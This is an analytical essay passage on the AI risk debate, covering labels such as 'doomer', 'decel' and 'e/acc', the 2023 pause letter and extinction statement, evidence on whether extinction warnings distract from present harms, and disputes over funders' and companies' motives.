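The word "doomer" is older than the AI dispute. In the 2000s it referred to people on internet forums who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down industrial society. Around 2018 it became the name of a cartoon character, a gloomy young man who smokes and has given up on life. Applied to AI, it suggests someone who is certain of disaster and resigned to it. Few of the people called doomers fit that description. It doesn't fit, for example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and lobbies for inspections of data centres.

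The safety community supplied some of the vocabulary behind the label "doomer". In a chapter of his 2014 book, Bostrom asks whether the default outcome is doom. Researchers ask one another for their "p(doom)", a personal probability of catastrophe. In a post dated April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". Some people now call themselves doomers, half in jest. Others object that the word makes a judgement about evidence sound like a mood. Accelerationists use it constantly, but so do ethics researchers. Gebru, for example, described Bengio as being in "full-blown Doomer mode". The AFP guide of September 2026, the month of a public campaign against safety advocates, still used "doomers" as the name for one camp.

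"Decel", short for "decelerationist", covers more people than "doomer", which refers to someone with a particular belief about the future. It can apply to anyone who would slow AI down for any reason, including Yudkowsky, an illustrator suing over copyright, and a civil servant who wants an audit of a hiring program. It also rhymes with "incel", the name of an online subculture of resentful single men, and the rhyme may have added to its popularity.

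Both insults became common among people who called themselves "e/acc". The name began on Twitter and in online newsletters in 2022, where a few pseudonymous writers combined a parody of "effective altruism" with "accelerationism", a term they took from the philosophy of Nick Land and others. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", was Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and then founded a computer chip company called Extropic. The founders argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into structures that capture and use more energy. They see life, markets and machine intelligence as stages in that process, and conclude that people should help it along. Even if the physics were right, it would not show that the process is good or that people should help it along.

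Few of those who put "e/acc" after their names online needed the physics behind it to adopt the label. It was easy to use and showed strangers which side they were on. In response, Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the rival name "d/acc" in November 2023, with the "d" standing mainly for "defensive". He wanted faster progress on technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, and more caution about superintelligence. Torres nonetheless counts him as a TESCREAList.

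At the Truthdig event, Gebru and Torres wondered whether to add e/acc to the acronym TESCREAL. Andreessen had already linked the two in his Twitter profile, which for a while in 2023 described him as both a "TESCREAList" and an AI accelerationist. He later removed "TESCREAList". Torres suspects that he realised it wasn't a compliment, although he may have been joking. One reader of Torres's later essay mentioned a Twitter group that has reclaimed the insult more successfully by calling itself "LGBTESCREAL".

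### Andreessen's list of enemies

In a section of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) headed "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life for six decades, and he lists the names under which it operates. "Existential risk" comes first, and later entries include "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". The list therefore groups existential risk, Bostrom's central concept, with tech ethics, Gebru's profession, and with trust and safety, the work of removing spam and threats from social networks.

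Each item can be a reason not to build something, or to build it later. Andreessen believes that delay kills, and he calls it a form of murder when someone dies because AI that could have saved them was held back. On that view, the reason for the delay hardly matters, so there is little point in distinguishing an engineer who fears extinction from a lawyer who fears discrimination. He states that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but a few lines later he names the "ivory tower" and its credentialed experts as the enemy.

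In the manifesto, Andreessen also criticizes his enemy's ideas for their origins, saying that many derive from Communism, but he offers no documents as evidence. Gebru and Torres use documents to trace one of these ideas, existential risk, to the Extropians, who were libertarians and admired free markets. Andreessen is almost certainly wrong about where this idea came from, and even if he were right, that wouldn't settle how large the risk is. He also ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos and Kurzweil, which supports Torres's view that accelerationists belong to the same intellectual family as the people they attack.

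### Names for critics and for oneself

Safety advocates have their own labels for opponents, such as "capability denier" for someone who refuses to admit what AI systems can do. The word "denier" comes from disputes over the Holocaust and climate change, and it implies that the evidence is conclusive and that only stubbornness or dishonesty can explain the doubt. The charge can be checked. If a critic said that no language model would ever do a certain task and models now do it, the critic was wrong. But people too often use the label on critics who made different claims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because institutions change slowly, and they could be right about that however capable the models become. Gebru and Torres's argument about testing gets stronger as systems take on more tasks.

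"Near-termist", a label for people who work on current harms, assumes that the main difference between the sides is how far ahead they look. Torres rejects this and claims to be a passionate advocate of long-term thinking, on nuclear waste and the climate for example, without accepting that humanity has a duty to fill the universe. Some safety advocates use "successionists" for people like Verdon who would let machines succeed humanity. Torres calls them "pro-extinctionists" and applies the term to Yudkowsky as well.

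The names that groups choose for themselves are usually flattering, which makes the groups harder to oppose. Effective altruists picked theirs from a list of candidates in 2011. People who disagree with rationalists, AI safety researchers, AI ethicists or techno-optimists likewise seem to be against reason, safety, ethics or hope. Groups therefore fight over these names. Gebru and Torres complain that AGI companies have taken over the word "safety". Yudkowsky, from the other side, complained that so many people used "AI safety" for things like stopping chatbots from swearing that he started to say "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, a clumsy term that nobody has tried to take over.

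### Who ends up with whom

Gebru and Torres group safety advocates with accelerationists, whereas Andreessen groups them with ethicists. Many safety advocates do expect AI to transform the world and hope it will eventually do so for the better, as accelerationists do. They also agree with ethicists that companies are building too fast and that governments should step in. Their opponents can emphasize whichever resemblance is more damaging, much as Tyndall emphasized the practical or the theoretical side of science to suit his audience.

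Emily Bender, who objected to calling the division between safety and ethics a "schism", would presumably reject Andreessen's grouping, and many safety researchers firmly reject Torres's. Labels based on people's visions of the distant future are a poor guide to the policies they want now. Brennan points out that Torres, who invented the TESCREAL label, supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Yudkowsky, the most famous doomer under that label, also wants a halt, though he would lift it once researchers had solved alignment. Both would therefore support a moratorium now, while Verdon and Andreessen would oppose it.

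## The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 was the first widely noticed proposal for a moratorium. Some of the people who most wanted to restrain AI companies attacked it, arguing mainly that warnings of human extinction draw attention and resources away from the harms AI is causing now. Safety researchers have been answering this distraction argument ever since.

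The argument is about the public agenda, the few problems that newspapers, funders and legislatures deal with at any one time. Extinction warnings could push other problems off that agenda whether or not the warnings are true. The worry predates the letter. In a 2022 interview quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that books like Tegmark's and Bostrom's make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

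### The pause letter and its first footnote

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made many demands besides the six-month pause. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Two of its four central questions were about machines that might replace people or escape their control, and the other two were about propaganda and job losses, which ethics researchers also study.

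Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed. The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet did not, according to Communications of the ACM. The institute's staff had written the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign, and that someone maliciously added false names after it leaked early.

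The letter opened with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The first work in the supporting footnote was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru complained angrily about the letter in a Twitter post quoted by the Mail & Guardian, saying that its writers cited the paper but "basically say the opposite of what we say".

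On 31 March the paper's four listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a joint reply. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed that it was time to act, but wanted action against companies that exploit workers and concentrate power. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* names transparency, accountability and the prevention of exploitative labour practices as the proper aims of regulation.

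In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark answered that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This doesn't answer Gebru's complaint, because the paper's authors rejected that very sentence. They had warned in the paper that people mistake fluent text for intelligence, and the letter cited it to support a warning about intelligent machines. The dispute over the footnote was also boundary-work. Citing the best-known paper in AI ethics made the letter look like the shared view of everyone who studies AI's risks, and the paper's authors publicly refused to give it that authority.

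The Future of Life Institute also denied that it was indifferent to present harms. In its answers to critics, it listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and environmental harm as serious problems, and said it had supported the European Union's AI Act. In October 2023, it joined the advocacy group Encode Justice in a letter proposing three US policies to address both current and future harms.

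### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it. They included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

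The signatories didn't ask for a pause, a law or a budget. An executive who would not sign the March letter could therefore sign the May statement without changing anything at work, and this made many critics suspicious of the signatories' motives. The organisers' explanation was that people found it hard to voice their worst fears about AI. In a preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they said they wanted to "open up discussion" and show how many experts shared these fears. A LessWrong post announcing the statement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming absurd. The organisers were thus open about wanting to change the agenda, although they also said in their press release that it was crucial to address harms people already feel.

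Critics replied within days, and *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of their reactions. The law professor Ryan Calo wrote that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, corrupting information and using up natural resources. The computer scientist Mark Riedl argued that attention and research funding are limited, and that a focus on extinction implies that other harms don't matter. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and thought its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. In a Scientific American essay, Alex Hanna and Bender contrasted the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity" with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft, and discrimination in housing and health care.

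### How the exchange became two camps

Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported that the March letter "has divided the AI community". The Reuters headline described experts as disowning a campaign, and the Fox Business headline described them as slamming it. These descriptions fit Gebru and Bender well enough, but not Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whom Reuters counted among the four experts expressing concern.

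Dori-Hacohen objected to how the letter used her work, but that work is about existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI systems already in use could make other catastrophes more likely. For example, a recommendation algorithm that spreads falsehoods might damage the political cooperation that countries need to prevent a nuclear war. Someone who holds this view can worry about extinction without expecting superintelligence, and can fight misinformation to make extinction less likely.

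Other people's positions also spanned the two camps. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that misinformation, effects on labour and safety are all risks, but not in the way the letter implied. VentureBeat reported that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind had both signed a later statement against AI harms. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, said that a working group she belonged to considered both present harms and uncertain future ones urgent.

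Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the split between ethics and safety is a "false binary". In the stereotypes they describe, the ethicist cares about social harms, blames social causes, thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified and rejects longtermism. The safety researcher cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and thinks the excitement is justified. According to the paper, ethics researchers complain that the safety camp is wealthy and homogeneous, wins over officials and students, and dismisses their work as "pet issues". Safety researchers complain that ethicists answer them with insults such as "spicy autocorrect", a name for language models, and never explain why they think an uncontrollable AI is impossible.

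Critics of extinction warnings also object to the usual vocabulary. If "safety" refers only to extinction, for example, a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty face match doesn't count as a safety problem.

Bristow and colleagues give several reasons why the binary fails. The communities overlap, disagree internally and want many of the same regulations, and both think that technology companies neglect their responsibilities. Open-source developers, security professionals and people in poorer countries fit neither stereotype. The divide doesn't match left and right either, since both include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. Bristow and colleagues warn that the stereotypes can become self-fulfilling. Once people sort themselves into two blocs, there are fewer "surprising validators", people whose agreement with the other side carries weight because it is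 unexpected.

The case against the stereotypes is convincing, but "false" is too strong a word for the binary. Bristow and colleagues themselves identify a root disagreement over how likely people are to lose control of AI, and they trace disputes about urgency, money and good faith back to it. They also find a difference in values, in that safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. Bristow and colleagues believe that only a minority rejects bridge-building, but they give no count and withhold references to those who do because the topic is so sensitive.

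Sætra and Danaher likewise call the two-camp split "arbitrary and unnecessary" and propose ordinary risk management instead. A competent board of a chemical company works to prevent spills this year and also prepares for the day when its whole business becomes unviable. Governments could similarly plot AI's risks by likelihood and impact and respond to each in proportion. Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse, on the grounds that choosing which risks to plot is political. Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of people working on present harms.

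### The argument in steps

The fullest account of how distraction would work comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema from the summer of 2023. They note that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can't study every danger, and funders must choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can fix on one subject. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

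1. Some resource for dealing with AI's harms is limited.
2. Extinction warnings increase the share of it that goes to existential risk.
3. That increase comes at the expense of present harms, rather than from unrelated subjects or new resources.
4. Present harms had the better claim to what they lost.

Therefore, extinction warnings leave people worse protected than they would otherwise be.

The resource can be media attention, money and talent, or lawmakers' time, and the argument may succeed for one of these and fail for another. The first premise is hard to deny in any version. Most of the dispute is over the third, because total attention to AI can grow. A parent who reads about rogue superintelligence may think less about football and more about the software that grades her daughter's essays.

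The fourth premise depends on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues compare it to an asteroid strike, a real danger but so improbable that governments sensibly spend little on it. They would continue research on existential risk but give it lower priority than climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent will reject the comparison, but could accept the first three premises and welcome the result, because they see the present harms as the distraction. Sætra and Danaher describe two opposite mistakes: failing to perceive a real existential risk and conjuring up an imaginary one. Data on how people divide their attention can't show which mistake a society is making.

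Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument differently in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians legislate for future systems. Their second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

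Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of this argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of AI. Executives are prominent in the debate because they are rich and powerful, and executives in industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues concede that "some" distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might pay to clean the training data, while one worried about loss of control might think that useless.

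This analysis is careful, but it offers a more plausible explanation without testing it. It also focuses on how companies and politicians behave, whereas the mechanism Richards and colleagues describe requires only that time and money be limited. Even if ChatGPT caused the whole investment boom, a foundation might still move its grants from work on bias to work on extinction risk. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute.

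### Attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with their opening lines, all on one of three subjects (AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits). ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

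The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings, with the P value in brackets. The P value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | +0.28 (0.00), 1–5 scale | – | +0.25 (0.01), 1–5 scale; +0.31 (0.25), 1–10 scale |
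| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | +0.18 (0.00), 1–5 scale | – | +0.12 (0.22), 1–5 scale; +0.14 (0.56), 1–10 scale |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (0.051), 1–10 scale | +0.11 (0.67), 1–10 scale |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (0.37), 1–10 scale | +0.07 (0.71), 1–10 scale |

If the headlines distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one of the seven is. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by about 0.4 points out of ten, and the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study found no such drop. Its participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that fears about alarmist coverage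 "may be exaggerated".

Their title is more definite than their results, since they describe the effects on immediate harms as mixed. But the experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias.

Evidence from people's behaviour outside experiments is similar but less reliable. Swoboda and colleagues draw on a late-2023 analysis of what happened to searches, followers, policies and grants after the two letters. Google searches for Gebru, Bender, Joy Buolamwini and other ethics advocates mostly held steady or rose, and several advocates gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Bender, a rise of 0.3 in searches for Buolamwini's organisation,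 the Algorithmic Justice League, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

The model assumes that no unmeasured cause affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a spring when AI was in the news every day. Searches for Bender are also a flawed measure of interest in present harms. When extinction is in the headlines, journalists need someone to say that it's nonsense, and their readers look that person up. Searches for Bender could therefore increase while fewer people read about wrongful arrests.

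### Money and talent

The same analysis compared grants from two large American foundations before and after the letters. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its support for DAIR went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Funding for this work did not disappear immediately after the letters, although some critics had expected it to.

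A slower or smaller loss is still possible. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so they may have approved some of the 2023 money before the letters appeared. Ethics groups could also receive more money than before but a smaller share of the total. And perhaps the foundations gave more because the extinction warnings alarmed them, in which case the warnings unintentionally helped the ethics groups.

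Companies did cut ethics researchers' jobs, but mostly for other reasons. Microsoft dismissed its whole AI ethics and society team during a round of about 10,000 layoffs, and Twitter's AI ethics researchers knew that Musk meant to eliminate their team once he took charge, according to Fortune (2023). Musk's signature on the pause letter understandably angered people who had worked in such teams, but the letter can't have caused the cuts, because both teams were gone before it appeared.

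Talent may matter more than money, because a doctoral student who spends five years on alignment can't spend them studying surveillance. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint, among others, that safety groups recruit undergraduates more effectively. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial against "doomsday" talk, mentions a Washington Post article about how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". But an increase in students working on AI safety would not show distraction by itself, because the ethics community loses only those who would otherwise have studied something like algorithmic bias, not those who would have gone into banking.

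### Law

Bender made the distraction argument to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that people who misjudge AI systems can end up worrying about "fantasy scenarios instead of real-world risks and harms". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee accepted much of this argument. The committee found the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article also argues that neither side's list of harms adequately covers those in poorer countries, and cites the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before large language models existed.

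The laws and orders that followed the letters mostly don't fit the argument. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights. Bryson's fear for the EU's AI Act did not come true either. The Act became law in 2024 and includes both rules for hiring and policing software and duties for makers of the most powerful general models.

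Swoboda and colleagues emphasize the example of California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it covered only the largest models. In 2025 he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk and, two weeks later, one on companion chatbots. On this record, legislators in one state could deal with both kinds of harm in the same session.

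The critics' best example is Britain's two-day AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers answered that existing bodies were better placed to handle present harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, as climate summits put warming ahead of local air pollution. That explanation is reasonable, but it also implies that extinction took up most of the limited agenda.

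Richards and colleagues also make a narrower legal argument, which these lists of bills don't address. They fear that a law written with superintelligence in mind could make present harms worse. For example, a government might restrict the open release of models to keep a dangerous one from spreading, which would make it harder for outsiders to inspect models for bias or compete with large companies. The remedies for the two kinds of harm would conflict even if legislators had unlimited time and attention.

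### What survey experiments cannot measure

The critics' best reply is that Hoes and Gilardi studied the wrong people. The distraction argument was always mainly about regulators, funders and editors, and a survey of the public doesn't measure how those groups divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but treats funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

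Ratings also differ from agendas because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a committee that holds a hearing on extinction can't use the same slot for one on wage theft. Participants in the first two studies did rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report for the distraction hypothesis come from the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than a legislator's staff get from months of briefings, open letters and calls from lobbyists.

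This reply defends the argument without giving any evidence for it. The critics claim that extinction warnings affect institutions, so it is up to them to show the effect. They would have to measure how institutions divide limited resources, such as hearing time, front pages and staff, and compare that with what would have happened without the warnings. The media version of the argument has had the hardest test, and the evidence so far counts against it among the public but not in newsrooms. The laws passed so far mostly count against the legal version, but nobody in this dispute has measured how legislators' use of their working time changed.

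The claim that extinction warnings draw money and talent away from present harms remains untested. A few grants to a few organisations can't show how funders divided their budgets, and neither side has offered data on where safety researchers would otherwise have worked. Funders could settle part of the question about money by publishing which applications they turned down before and after May 2023. Universities could settle part of the question about talent by asking new doctoral students in AI safety what their second choice of subject was.

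## Attacks on opponents' money and motives

Many critics distrusted the extinction statement of May 2023 because chief executives of AI companies had signed it, and they asked what those executives stood to gain. People in all four communities ask this about their opponents. The question is reasonable because someone who can't check a claim has to rely on the speaker's word, which is good evidence only if the speaker wouldn't have made the claim had it been false.

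People who attack motives in the AI dispute often start by discounting a warning and end by treating it as a sign that there is no danger. A financial motive can make a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her roof needs replacing. An inspector on a flat fee recommends replacement for 90 per cent of bad roofs and 10 per cent of sound ones, so if he recommends it for hers, the probability that the roof is bad rises to about 69 per cent. A roofer who would get the job recommends replacement for 95 per cent of bad roofs but also for 60 per cent of sound ones, so his recommendation raises it only to about 28 per cent. A roofer who recommends replacement to everybody leaves it at 20 per cent. His financial interest doesn't push it any lower, because it has no bearing on the condition of the roof.

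Both sides accuse their opponents of having financial motives. Critics of AI companies say that executives talk about extinction to advertise their products, or to win safety rules that will keep competitors out. Safety advocates say that AI investors fund the opposition to safety rules.

### Extinction warnings as advertising

Some critics say that warnings of AI catastrophe are hype that makes the technology seem powerful and therefore worth investing in. Ethics researchers made this charge against the 2023 pause letter, and people on both left and right still make it. Some of the evidence dates from February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later. The caution may have been genuine, but it also brought GPT-2 far more press than a routine release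 would have. Critics can now also point to Anthropic, whose chief executive warns of catastrophe while the company heads towards what eNCA calls a "historic" sale of shares to the public.

The usual reply is that other industries play down the dangers of their products, as Swoboda and colleagues observed about tobacco. The charge that AI companies' warnings are advertising got a rough test in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all called for restraint. The growing alarm about AI "sent stocks falling", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report. Investors who took the warnings for advertising should have bought shares. But a few days of share prices can't settle whether the charge is true, because investors were also reacting to the prospect of new rules, and executives may misjudge how people will respond to their advertising.

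The charge also fits executives better than others who warn about AI. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before anyone sold chatbots, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that more than 1,300 AI workers had called for the country to slow development. Many such workers own shares in their employers and would probably lose money if it did. A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. A company that warns of danger and presents itself as more careful than its rivals may win customers and recruits from them, even if the warning hurts the industry as a whole.

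### Safety rules as protection for incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start in the United States since 1938. Rules that apply equally to every company can still protect large ones, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $5 million safety audit costs 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion and 50% for one that brings in $10 million.

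Altman lent the charge some support in May 2023, when he suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Andreessen made the charge central to an essay the following month. He borrowed a distinction from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were shut. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI and the bootleggers are executives who want protection from startups and open-source software. He added that some apparent Baptists, including professional AI ethicists and safety experts, are "paid to be doomers". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors,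 according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The best-known clash over regulatory capture began in October 2025 with an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark wrote that people who look closely at today's AI systems find real creatures. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

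Clark answered that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and that the company now saw the importance of a federal standard. A week later Amodei published a longer defence. He pointed out that California's new law on catastrophic risk, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic was trying to hold back startups, but it doesn't fully clear the company. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such plans, so it had little to do, while less careful competitors had to catch up. That advantage could be a motive for supporting the law. But a business that lobbies for a standard because it believes in it would gain the same advantage if it already met the standard, as an organic farmer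 would from limits on pesticides.

A better test is whether a company supports rules that would hurt it more than its rivals. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown doesn't clearly pass this test. Anthropic had some of the strongest models and a great deal to lose, but a slowdown that binds every company can also preserve the leader's lead.

### Effective altruists in Washington

In late 2023, Politico brought the question of who pays for AI policy to a wide audience with two long reports on effective altruists in Washington. Much of the effective altruists' funding came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation paid for policy fellows through a programme called Horizon. *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a Naked Capitalism blog post that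 quotes the first report at length, includes the foundation's description of the fellows' work, which mentions "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". At least two fellows appear in photographs from a Senate forum on AI that was closed to the press.

In the second report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Politico found staff funded by Open Philanthropy in all three Senate offices that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had asked to investigate AI. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. A biosecurity researcher called all this "an epic infiltration". Critics suspected that the funders, some with close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted to distract Washington from AI's present harms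 and protect the leading companies from competition. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, offered a less sinister reason for limiting competition. He said many effective altruists think a few closely watched companies are safer than a large number of companies.

Several of the researchers who criticised the funders would speak only anonymously because they feared losing grants. Their fear is better evidence of a social boundary than any insult, since it shows people adjusting what they say in public to protect their jobs. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said on the record that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic to win more money from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the foundation's first grant, in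 2016, and that the foundation had never paid it to work on existential risks. The center's grant applications from those years would help show who was right.

Other remarks in the report are just mockery. Connell described effective altruists as vegans who run marathons, and said people could spot them because they often go by three initials, like Sam Bankman-Fried.

Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that people had dismissed its work on pandemics as speculative until COVID arrived. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI and asked critics to weigh the arguments. Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, turned the charge around. He said that people who accused effective altruists of distracting Congress were "full of it", and that funders had put billions of dollars into "woke" politics, creating "astroturfed" activists of their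 own. (Astroturfing means disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one.)

Politico's reporting shows that one foundation had a great deal of influence over who advised Congress on AI, but not that the advisers said things they didn't believe. A foundation can find people who share its views and pay them to work on Capitol Hill, where sincere advisers may be more persuasive than cynical ones. An office with a free expert on engineered viruses and none on face recognition will hear more about viruses. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thought the people who warned him about existential threats believed what they said, but wondered why very few of them asked him to regulate biased face recognition. His remark provides some of the evidence about legislators that the distraction argument otherwise lacks, though it is only one member's impression.

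Accelerationists later made the funding central to their case. In November 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. Sacks's claim that the groups manufactured the public's distrust doesn't follow from her findings, because people can dislike AI for their own reasons. Many Americans, for example, object to how much electricity data centres use.

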